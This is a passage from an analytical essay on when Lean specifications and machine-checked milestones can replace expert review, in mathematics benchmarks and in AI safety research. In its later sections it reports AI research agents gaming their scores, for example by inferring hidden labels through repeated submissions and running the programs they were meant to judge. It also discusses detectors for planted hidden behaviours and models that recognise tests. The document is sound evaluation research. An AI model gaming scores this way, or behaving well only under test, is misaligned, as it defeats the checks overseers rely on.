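Such a search can also be open to the public. Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge* invites people to find errors in solidity-lean, a formal description in Lean of Solidity, a language for Ethereum blockchain programs. The description can be run, so it predicts what any Solidity program will do. Entrants must find a program that behaves differently from the prediction when compiled with the standard compiler and run on Ethereum's virtual machine, for example by returning another value or giving another error. Finding one may take great skill, but the organisers can check it just by running the program both ways.

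That works because there is a second system to compare with. An open conjecture has no such system, so checking its formal statement for errors would have to rely on special cases that mathematicians already understand. Some mistakes also leave no counterexample. A Lean statement can be true and provable but slightly weaker than intended, and then somebody has to explain why the difference matters.

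A search that finds no errors is harder to interpret, because the specification might be sound or the search might be poor. One way to test the auditor is to plant errors in statements that people have already checked carefully and count how many it finds. If it finds 45 out of 50, then its finding no errors in a new statement is some evidence that the statement is sound. But people will tend to plant the kinds of mistakes they already know about, such as dropped hypotheses and misplaced brackets, so the test may overstate how well the auditor finds mistakes that nobody has thought of.

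## When is auditing the specification cheaper than reviewing the work?

Auditing the specification takes less effort than reviewing the work when many people or AI systems attempt the same goal, or when the work is far longer than the specification. Reviewing the work takes less effort for a one-off result that needs new definitions. For very hard goals, false passes may be as common as genuine ones, so experts have to audit the specification and also review any work that passes.

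### Counting the hours

Suppose an expert needs r hours on average to review each of N attempts at a goal. Reviewing them all takes N × r hours.

With a machine-checked milestone, experts instead spend s hours writing and auditing the specification, and m hours repairing it when somebody finds a mistake. If k of the N attempts pass, and experts still inspect each pass for i hours, the milestone is cheaper when

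s + m + k × i < N × r

Here are three invented cases:

| Situation | N | r | s + m | k | i | Review everything | Use a milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many attempts at one goal | 50 | 12 | 40 | 2 | 10 | 600 hours | 60 hours |
| One enormous proof | 1 | 5,000 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 5,000 hours | 50 hours |
| One short proof with new definitions | 1 | 40 | 150 | 1 | 10 | 40 hours | 160 hours |

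The milestone is so clearly the better choice in the top two rows that the exact numbers hardly matter. With 50 attempts, the specification could take almost 580 hours before review became the better choice. The bottom row is also realistic, since at a minute per line, the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups would take 93 hours to read. Spending that long is worthwhile for a theorem whose proof on paper fills thousands of pages, but not for a ten-page article.

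The hours saved are

(N − k) × r + k × (r − i) − (s + m)

Nobody has to read the N − k attempts that fail, which saves r hours on each. Each attempt that passes saves only the difference in hours between a full review and an inspection. If every attempt passes and experts read each one in full, the milestone saves no time, and the hours spent on the specification are extra work.

AI systems make mistakes that take effort to recognise. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems, has experts referee their written proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) reports that the systems tended to work through routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that don't contain the claimed result. One submission relied on a false lemma, and the referees had to construct a counterexample to show that the lemma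 was false. In the project's next round, every submission from a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 contained major errors (First Proof, 2026). A proof checker would have rejected all of these submissions without using any expert's time.

However, the length of a Lean proof can exaggerate the time saved by auditing its specification. An OpenAI model's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains. A referee would have read the 18 pages, so r should be the time needed to review the most readable version of the work, not the code.

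When estimating the work of auditing a specification, it is easy to leave out repairs. When Epoch AI audited its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026, it corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection limits one kind of repair work by never changing a published snapshot. Corrections go into the next version, so old scores stay comparable, but known mistakes stay in the old version. The audited sample of 100 still contains its four unprovable statements, so *Formal Conjectures* gives 96% as the highest possible score.

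### What share of passes are false?

The earlier example of 1,000 open problems, in which two thirds of the accepted proofs were false passes, is one case of a general formula. It needs three quantities:

- e is the share of specifications with a flaw that lets unintended work pass.
- q is the chance that somebody passes a flawed specification.
- p is the chance that somebody meets a sound one.

If you pick a specification at random, the chance that it is flawed and somebody passes it is e × q. The chance that it is sound and somebody meets it is (1 − e) × p. The share of passes that are false is therefore

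e·q / (e·q + (1 − e)·p)

Take 1,000 specifications with e = 0.03 and q = 1. Thirty are flawed, and all thirty produce a false pass. The number of genuine passes depends on how hard the goals are:

| p | False passes | Genuine passes | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 30 | 29 | 51% |
| 0.25 | 30 | 243 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 582 | 5% |

These numbers are illustrative because they come from different sets of problems. The 3% for e comes from the audit of 100 Formal Conjectures statements, three of which were weaker than intended. Most of the AI systems with access to Lean while they worked proved between 59% and 68% of the same statements, which suggests a p of about 0.6, but that set excludes open problems. On FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 problems that were all open in August 2026, the best model in the first test scored 3%. By 29 October, people and AI systems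 had together solved 17 of the 68, or 25%, according to the benchmark's page.

The estimate of e is imprecise because it comes from only three flawed statements in a sample of 100. Given sampling error, e could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the top row's 51% could be anywhere from 17% to 76%. Setting q to 1 is also pessimistic, because at most two of the three weak statements had a trivial shortcut.

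The formula also counts every pass of a flawed specification as false, which is slightly too harsh. The Lean statement of Erdős's problem 124 at first included an unintended hypothesis, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof did not use it. The proof therefore also established the statement without the hypothesis, although that statement was still the easier version of the problem.

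When e is small, the ratio of false to genuine passes is roughly e × q to p. Most passes are therefore genuine only if exploitable flaws are rarer than successes. An error rate that would be harmless in a set of exercises can make most passes false in a set of famous open problems, where successes are rare.

### Inspecting the passes

More careful auditing at the start would reduce false passes, but to get them down to 5% of all passes with p = 0.03 and q = 1, no more than about one specification in 630 could have an exploitable flaw. None of the audits described earlier has been shown to be nearly that accurate.

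Inspecting the passes is more practical because hard goals produce few of them. In the top row of the table, experts would spend 590 hours inspecting 59 passes, at ten hours each, instead of auditing 1,000 specifications again. With p = 0.6, inspecting all 612 passes would take over 6,000 hours, but only one in twenty is false, so checking a sample might be enough. Harder milestones therefore need a larger share of their passes inspected, but not necessarily more inspection in total.

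The Formal Conjectures team, which inspects every claimed solution to an open conjecture, sometimes learns that a problem wasn't open. Since freezing a set of 100 open problems, the team has reclassified 17 of them as solved. Three of the 17 had already been settled in the literature, but the people who formalized them didn't know.

Failed proof attempts are also useful, because they are evidence against a loophole. Suppose that e and p are both 0.03, and that a strong prover finds an exploitable flaw 90% of the time. On statements that no prover has tried, 48% of its passes will be false. If it fails on a statement, the chance of an exploitable flaw drops from 3% to about 0.3%. If an equally strong second prover then passes some of the statements that the first failed to prove, only about 9% of those passes will be false. This assumes that the two provers fail independently, which is too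 optimistic if both miss the same kinds of flaw. Even so, the lower risk of a false pass is a good reason to run a strong prover on a milestone before announcing it. The Formal Conjectures team runs AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on new submissions before accepting them.

However, inspection comes too late for some uses. An AI developer who rewards a model for each pass during training will have rewarded the false passes before an expert inspects them. A prize committee can wait for the inspection, but if it finds a flaw after somebody has met the published terms, it must either pay for the wrong result or change the rules. Both the developer and the committee need a low e from the start.

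### One expert or thirty referees

FrontierMath Erdős and First Proof both test AI on research mathematics. Experts do most of their work for FrontierMath Erdős before any model has tried a problem, but for First Proof they do most of it after the systems have submitted their answers.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose the problems for FrontierMath Erdős from 652 still open. He picked those he thought hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Fifty of the 68 formal statements came from Formal Conjectures. Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each against the original problem.

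Bloom also had to decide what some of the problems were. When a problem contained several possible questions, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. One problem is to find how many colours you need to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but the benchmark requires a claim that a model can prove or disprove, so it has three conjectures, one for each number.

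In *FrontierMath Erdős*, each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Comparator, a Lean tool that matches a proof to a trusted statement, determines whether the attempt succeeded. Five models made 340 attempts in the first test. Two counted as successes, both by GPT-6 Astra, and nobody had to read the other 338. Epoch AI then reused the statements for further attempts with larger budgets, and GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems.

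First Proof's first formally graded round, in June 2026, used ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions; the fortieth was lost to a technical fault. Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days, and two or three of them judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. If all thirty worked eight hours a day, the meeting took 480 expert hours, or about 12 per solution. At that rate, refereeing 340 written proofs would take about 4,200 hours.

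| | FrontierMath Erdős, first test | First Proof, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 68 open conjectures | 10 solved but unpublished problems |
| Expert work before the test | One expert chose the problems and reviewed 18 new statements | Contributors wrote out solutions, and another expert refereed each |
| Attempts | 340 | 40 |
| Expert work on each attempt | None unless it passes | Two or three referees |
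| Result | 2 attempts passed | 7 problems had at least one passing solution |

First Proof has to repeat this work for every new set of systems. Thirty reviewers met in October 2026 to grade five more, and another round will follow in January 2027. Each round also needs new problems, because the organisers publish the solutions. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced the project, notes that producing unpublished research questions with answers of a suitable length takes "substantial human effort".

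A team that misses the referees' meeting can't simply add its system to the results. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a separate run of an AI system called Ansatz on the same ten problems. Ansatz's own review procedure determined which problems were recorded as solved, while referees judged the four official systems. By contrast, anyone can run a new model on FrontierMath Erdős and get a verdict from the same checker.

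First Proof has found ways to get more from its referees. In October, a wrong solution could receive a negative score for correctness, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this makes the burden of reading wrong proofs part of the evaluation. Anthropic's system, Siege, left some problems blank, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the June referee reports into a test for AI systems that grade proofs, keeping only solutions on which the referees agreed. If such graders become reliable, r will fall for everyone.

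### What the comparison leaves out

Comparing Bloom's 18 reviews with 480 hours of refereeing understates the work behind FrontierMath Erdős. The benchmark depends on Mathlib, which many people built and reviewed over years, and on the 50 statements that Formal Conjectures contributors had already written. Formal Conjectures has 251 files of supporting definitions and results, and experienced Lean users audited its general setup and first problems before its release. Bloom had also been cataloguing Erdős's problems since 2023.

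Epoch AI also reduced its work by including only conjectures that could be stated with Mathlib's existing definitions or short additions to them. First Proof has no such limit. One of its June problems is about von Neumann algebras, and Kallel and El Louadi doubted that anyone suitable in that subject would have days to spend on an audit. For a Lean version of that problem, s might well have exceeded the roughly 48 hours that referees spent on the four solutions.

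Epoch AI has not finished its audit either. Its staff say that the 18 new statements are fairly simple and have passed an initial review, but they describe themselves as "not Lean experts" and want more people to check the statements. Having two or three referees for each First Proof solution is a higher standard than having one reviewer for each new statement, and matching it would at least double the reviewing part of s.

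So far the statements seem to have held up. In his summaries of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions, Bloom treats all five as answers to the intended problems. If each statement had a 3% chance of producing a false pass, the chance of seeing none in 68 would be about 13%. This is weak evidence that these statements are better than the Formal Conjectures sample, as you would expect when an expert has chosen simple ones.

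The referees also assessed attribution and the approach a proof took, which no proof checker does. In June three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them reused his arguments, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing the paper. The third cited it, but only as background for a different part of the proof. The organisers write that they would have flagged a human for plagiarism. Lean would have accepted a formal version of any of these proofs. On another problem, one system impressed the referees with a correct solution that took a different route from the human one.

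One of the June problems had no complete answer to turn into a milestone. In this problem, you have some weights that add up to 1, toss a biased coin for each with probability p of heads (not the p in the formula above), and add up the weights whose coins land heads. The total is p on average, and the question is for which values of p it is at least p with probability at least p.

The contributors had proved that this happens whenever p is below about 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that it might hold up to 1/3, but thought proving this could be as hard as proving a conjecture open for almost 40 years. One AI system did not find their argument, but proved the claim for p = 1/n with n ≥ 2 and for p = 2/n with n ≥ 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees recommended passing the solution with minor revisions, and they considered part of it new. If First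 Proof had set the contributors' theorem as a milestone in Lean, this solution would have failed.

Referees can also accept a proof with a gap. When First Proof's referees found an error, they still passed the solution if they trusted a competent mathematician to repair it without a second review. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so a system with the right idea can run out of money while filling in standard results that Mathlib lacks. *FrontierMath Erdős* warns that its scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason. Some of the work that referees would have done becomes computing time, which is usually easier to buy than an expert's attention. The first run of GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $20,000, and all of Epoch AI's attempts with it came to more than $220,000.

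### Statements written before the answer

A formal statement can also be useful to people who had no part in the test it was written for. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that a polynomial map from a space to itself has a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Alpöge has also announced a solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere can have a consistent system of complex coordinates.

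Formal Conjectures already contained statements of both problems. *Formal Conjectures* reports that formal proofs against those statements confirmed both results. The later proof of the Riemann hypothesis had the same advantage.

A ready-made statement probably saved much more work for the Hopf problem than for the Jacobian conjecture. To check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, you calculate the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place. A computer can do this quickly without Lean once the map and the points are published, so r was already small. The solution to the Hopf problem constructs a complicated geometric object and has to show that it is the six-dimensional sphere, which would take an expert far longer to review.

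OpenAI worked in the opposite order on its ten results of August 2026. According to the company's account, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. Because the Lean statements were written last, readers had to audit them when the claims were already news.

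Writing statements in advance can take many more hours per solved problem, because nobody knows which ones people will need. Formal Conjectures contains 1,642 open conjectures. If each statement took five hours to write and audit, the total would be about 8,200 hours. If people eventually solve 100 of them, that is 82 hours per solved problem rather than five. The unsolved ones are still useful for testing models, but someone who cares only about confirmed discoveries should use the higher figure.

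### A small fixed cost, or the same experts again?

The audit is arguably a small, fixed amount of work because it doesn't grow with the number of attempts or the length of the proof. Bloom's review of a statement is as useful for the five-hundredth model as for the first, and a proof of 1.2 million lines doesn't need a longer statement than one of 18 pages. The only work that keeps growing is k × i, which rises with the number of apparent discoveries, and mathematicians would want to look at those anyway. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems solved in the last few months. At that rate, a method that requires more reviewing with every attempt will soon run out of referees.

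The opposing case is that the milestone needs the same scarce experts and depends more heavily on each of them. A referee who misjudges one First Proof solution may get one verdict wrong, and a second referee may catch the mistake, but if Bloom misreads a Lean statement, every model's result on that problem is wrong in the same way. When the goal is so hard that half the passes are false, an expert also has to inspect every pass.

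Even with machine-checkable milestones, experts also have to read the proofs if anyone is to learn from them. To understand how GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős had posed in 1931, Bloom reworked the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points). He describes his write-ups of the five solutions as placeholders until experts prepare proper papers. Verification doesn't require this reading, and mathematicians can do it at their own pace.

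Both cases can be right, because total hours can fall while hours per person rise. First Proof's 480 hours come to 16 for each referee. If Bloom spent 50 hours choosing problems, reviewing statements and studying solutions, that would be about a tenth of First Proof's total but three times what each referee spent. This is worthwhile as long as Bloom is willing to do it. In a field where only two or three people could take his place, the milestone would stop when they lost interest.

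## Can goals in AI safety research be set and checked this way?

Many goals in AI safety research can be set and checked this way, but nobody has yet written a specification that lets a program decide whether an AI system is safe. A computer can check the proof of a theorem about an idealized agent, or score a lie detector on a test. A person still has to argue that the theorem or the score applies to a real system, and experts often disagree about such arguments.

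Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of it, which Carlsmith calls "number go up", aims to improve a number, such as how often a model lies. "Normal science", which for him includes mathematics, relies on experiments and proofs, and experts have usually agreed about the results. People can evaluate "conceptual research" only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy, and their disagreements tend to last.

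| Goal | Example | What the specification has to capture | Can a machine decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | An ideal agent of a certain kind never resists being switched off | The agent, its choices and what counts as resisting | Yes, once the statement is in Lean |
| Score | A training method halves the rate at which a model lies under pressure | What counts as a lie, and which situations to test | Yes, given the data and scoring code |
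| Conceptual claim | A model that passes these tests won't seek power after its release | How behaviour in tests relates to behaviour after release | No |

Carlsmith categorizes research by how people can check it, not by the skills it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions. One project can need several kinds of evaluation. For example, Lean could check the theorem in the table, but not whether future AI systems will resemble the ideal agent.

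*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety research depends so heavily on such judgements. Developers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty in tests. Someone then has to combine the results. Extra tests add little if they share a weakness, as with AI judges that overlook the same errors. If there is a 5% chance that a dangerous model can recognise every test and behave well in it, the tests will miss it at least 5% of the time, however many there are and even if every score is correct.

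Some conceptual work can be scored. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measuring whether people who miss them can find them with AI help. A computer can mark the answers, but this test has the same limit as testing an auditor with errors planted in Lean statements.

### A theorem about shared concepts

Wentworth, whose essay on outsourcing alignment research used the sketch about seven red lines, also works with David Lorell on *natural latents*. Suppose somebody secretly picks one of two coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Alice tosses the chosen coin 100 times, and then Bob does the same. If Alice gets mostly heads, Bob probably will too. But once you know which coin it is, Alice's results don't help you predict Bob's. You can also identify the coin from either person's results alone. These two properties make the coin's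 identity a natural latent.

The hope is that human and artificial minds will use many of the same natural latents as concepts. People might then be able to find their own concepts inside an AI system.

Real cases fit the definition only approximately. For two observations X and Y, the error of a latent V is

I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)

The first term measures how much X and Y still reveal about each other once you know V. The second measures how much X adds to what Y reveals about V, and the third is the same with X and Y swapped. All three are zero for a perfect natural latent.

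A latent can be partly random, so that X and Y together don't determine its value. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that a function of X and Y, which has no such randomness, can always do nearly as well. They thought they had a proof, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it. In 2026, after about a month of work with AI models, Lorell published a Lean proof. It shows that for any X and Y with finitely many possible values, some function of them has an error at most 1,771 times that of any latent.

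Readers asked whether the AI had proved the intended theorem. One of them had formalized the conjecture by hand before Lorell published his version. Some short extra Lean code derived this reader's statement from Lorell's proof, and Comparator accepted the result. This is better evidence than an AI reviewer's approval, because two people had written the specification separately and the kernel confirmed that the proof covered both versions.

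An extension of the theorem shows how easily this can go wrong. Another participant used GPT-5.6 to prove a version for any number of observations, read the statements and definitions, and was happy with them. The participant later noticed that the theorem covered latents recoverable from *all but one* of the observations, instead of latents recoverable from *any one* of them, as intended. With two observations these mean the same thing, so comparing the new statement with the original theorem wouldn't have revealed the mistake. With three, the intended latent must be recoverable from each observation alone, while the other need only be recoverable from each pair. The participant then added proofs covering both versions.

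Participants also disagreed somewhat about which theorem was worth having. One wanted the function to match the latent on the first term of the error, instead of only keeping the total small. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin toss and Y a noisy copy of it, and let V reveal X 1% of the time and otherwise reveal nothing. V makes the first term slightly smaller than any function that ignores X and Y can, so such functions aren't allowed. But for any other function, the other two terms add up to at least 100 times as much as for V. This ratio can be made arbitrarily large by having V reveal X less often, so no constant works for this version.

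### From the theorem to a real AI system

Even the intended theorem can be too weak to use. Suppose the best latent has an error of 0.01 bits. With a constant of 1,771, the theorem guarantees a function with an error of at most 17.71 bits. But if X is a single yes-or-no observation, a function that ignores the data already has an error of at most 1 bit, so the theorem adds nothing. Others soon reduced the constant to below 7, which guarantees an error below 0.07 bits in the same example. The constant can't go below 2. The first proof would have met a milestone that required only some finite constant.

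To apply the theorem to a language model, researchers would first have to choose X and Y, such as the model's internal activity on two passages of the same document. They would then have to show that some latent has a small error, that the model uses it, and that it corresponds to a human concept such as honesty. Lean can't check any of this from the theorem. Experiments could test parts of it, but the milestone would then include a score as well as a proof.

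As with the Navier–Stokes problem earlier, it is useful to ask whether you would be satisfied if somebody proved this and nothing else. One participant who had put a lot of AI effort into the constant didn't think the problem was particularly important to the wider research on shared concepts. The theorem may still be worth proving, but counting such proofs would be a poor way to measure progress in AI safety.

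### Automated researchers with a score to raise

Scores are easier to connect with real models because researchers get them by training and testing models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a problem meant to resemble people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. The metric is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

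PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (best score − weak model's score)

The best score is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the best score is 80%, and a new method gets the strong model to 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. On two other tasks, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method reached 0.75 in maths but made coding worse.

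The researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the gain was 0.5 points, which could have been noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The researchers ran only one trial and suspect that they applied the method badly.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could ignore the weak model. In coding, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They couldn't see the correct test labels, but they could submit predictions and get a score back, so they could work out the label for an example by changing its prediction and seeing whether the score went up.

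None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on harder or less familiar questions didn't always help, because some shortcuts in maths and coding worked there too. The scores on entirely new tasks are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had used their test scores to decide what to try next.

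People had to choose a problem with a single objective measure, remove shortcuts from the data, disqualify the entries that cheated, and decide what the results implied. They could read the winning methods in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing tests.

### Ten more failures, and what the checks missed

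*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce each problem in a small open model. Each test score was the percentage of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new method closed. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps gets a combined score of 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%.

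The researchers kept a further test hidden from the agents. The agents' best-scoring method for each of the ten problems beat the original model on this test. It also beat the best human idea on the seven problems for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas. The comparison with humans favours the agents, though, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

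An AI monitor looked for cheating in 1,601 attempts and confirmed it in 39. In most of those 39, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. The monitor can't show how many cheats it missed, but cheating is unlikely to explain the main results because performance improved on the hidden test.

The tests themselves needed an audit, so before accepting one, people inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check whether the labels were right and whether the test provoked the behaviour. This is a sensible minimum, but it can't rule out a substantial error rate. Even if all 25 labels are right, up to about 11% of the labels in the whole test could still be wrong, at the 95% confidence level.

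The researchers also checked whether each method made the model less capable. They rejected a method only if the new model's range of plausible scores was entirely below the old model's. With 200 or 300 questions in each test, a drop of less than about 11 points would normally pass. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. A reader who saw only "preserves general capability" in the abstract could easily miss this.

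### One milestone, word by word

One milestone that sounds precise is for a detector to find 95 percent of planted hidden behaviours in unseen models, with 1 percent false alarms. For example, a model might be biased towards one country but deny it. Researchers plant the behaviour by training the model, so they know the right answer and a computer can count the detector's successes.

An auditor would have to settle what nearly every word means:

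| Words in the milestone | What the auditor must settle |
|---|---|
| "finds" | Does the detector have to name the behaviour, and how many guesses does it get? |
| "95 percent" | Is this an average, or does it apply to every kind of behaviour? |
| "planted" | Do planted behaviours resemble those that arise naturally? |
| "hidden behaviours" | Does an automatic response count, or only deliberate deception? |
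| "unseen models" | Are the behaviours and training methods new too, and who chose the models? |
| "1 percent false alarms" | How many models without hidden behaviours will the test include? |

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and an AI judge counted a success if any of them was right. This scoring rule is reasonable for comparing investigation tools but too generous for the milestone. A detector given the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time without examining the model.

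The choice of test models could determine whether a detector meets the milestone. The agent succeeded 51.3% of the time, averaged across tools, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had fairly weak training against confessing. It succeeded only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A detector that finds 99% of behaviours in easy models and 40% in hard ones would reach 95% overall if about 93% of the test models were easy. The milestone should therefore require 95% for each kind of model, and the detector's developers should not choose the models.

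Measuring the false alarm rate takes many clean models. Even if the detector raises no false alarms, it takes 299 clean models to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. A model counts as clean if nobody planted anything in it, but it may still have problems. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their original model already had quirks, so an investigator might find a real problem that the answer key doesn't include. Under the milestone, this would count as a false alarm, although it may be what people want the detector to find.

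A 1% false alarm rate may also be less useful than it sounds. If one real model in 1,000 has a dangerous hidden behaviour, the detector will raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. That could be fine if experts can investigate each alarm, but not if an alarm automatically blocks a model's release.

The hardest question in the table is whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones. Training a model to do one odd thing may leave detectable traces, while a behaviour that emerges gradually during ordinary training might not. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise a related problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, without intending to make Alice believe anything. A detector that recognises this reflex might miss a model that plans its lies. Researchers can change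 the information the model has about Alice and see whether its behaviour changes, but they still have to interpret the results.

The milestone also doesn't specify what information the models have about the test. A model that recognises the test could behave normally until it ends. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher that reveals the test's purpose to the model by naming a file `scheming_test.py`. An auditor could require a second round in which the models are told how the detector works, or have been trained to evade it. If the score falls from 95% to 30%, the first score is weak evidence that the detector would catch a capable model trying to avoid it.

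The milestone would still be useful after these repairs because it would let people compare detectors. For example, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for revealing a planted behaviour without knowing its trigger, by retraining a limited number of the model's parameters on a small fixed dataset. The method has worked in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it properly with the alternatives, which a shared test could make possible. A detector that fails on planted behaviours probably shouldn't be trusted with natural ones, but passing is much weaker evidence that it will find them.

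### What people can still correct

People have very different roles in two libraries of AI-written mathematics. In Tau Ceti, which supplied definitions for the classification of finite simple groups, people write and review *roadmaps*, plans for which mathematics to build and how. AI systems then write the Lean code and review one another's work, following rules that people wrote. The rules require reviewers to look for misformalizations and for statements that are true only because nothing satisfies their hypotheses. People can report problems in the code, but AI systems fix them.

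LeanFrontier has no such reviewers and accepts any contribution that passes its automatic checks. According to its documentation, "Nobody reads the mathematics before it lands". People control the acceptance rules and decide whose accepted work the system may add without a maintainer.

LeanFrontier could accept a true theorem about the earlier definition of a perfect number that accidentally included 0, since the definition is legal Lean. People could change the rules for future contributions, but a rule that catches this mistake would have to include the correct definition of a perfect number. An ordinary contributor couldn't remove the theorem, because the system rejects submissions that delete earlier results. In Tau Ceti, an AI reviewer might notice the mistake, and a mathematician who noticed it later could ask for a correction. People could also prevent the mistake by putting the right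 definition in the roadmap.

LeanFrontier's approach suits mathematics because a badly chosen theorem does little harm if nobody uses it, and the kernel guarantees that it is at least true. The approach could also work for the formal parts of safety research, such as supporting lemmas for a theorem whose statement people have already audited. It would be reckless for safety scores, because agents have already raised such scores in ways their designers didn't foresee, and a developer might release a dangerous model because of a false pass.

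Tau Ceti's division of work is a better model. People would choose the safety problems, write the rules for judging evidence and inspect the tests, while AI systems ran the experiments. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. They also make each agent describe its method before training, then freeze the description so that the agent can't change it once the results are in.

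But Tau Ceti's way of correcting definitions doesn't carry over well to safety research. Its organisers distrust AI-written definitions at first and expect them to become more trustworthy as people prove more theorems with them. A wrong definition can stay in a library until somebody finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues warn that safety research can't rely on such late correction, because a developer may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. People would therefore have to examine the evidence again before each release, even if they had approved the roadmap and every test on it.
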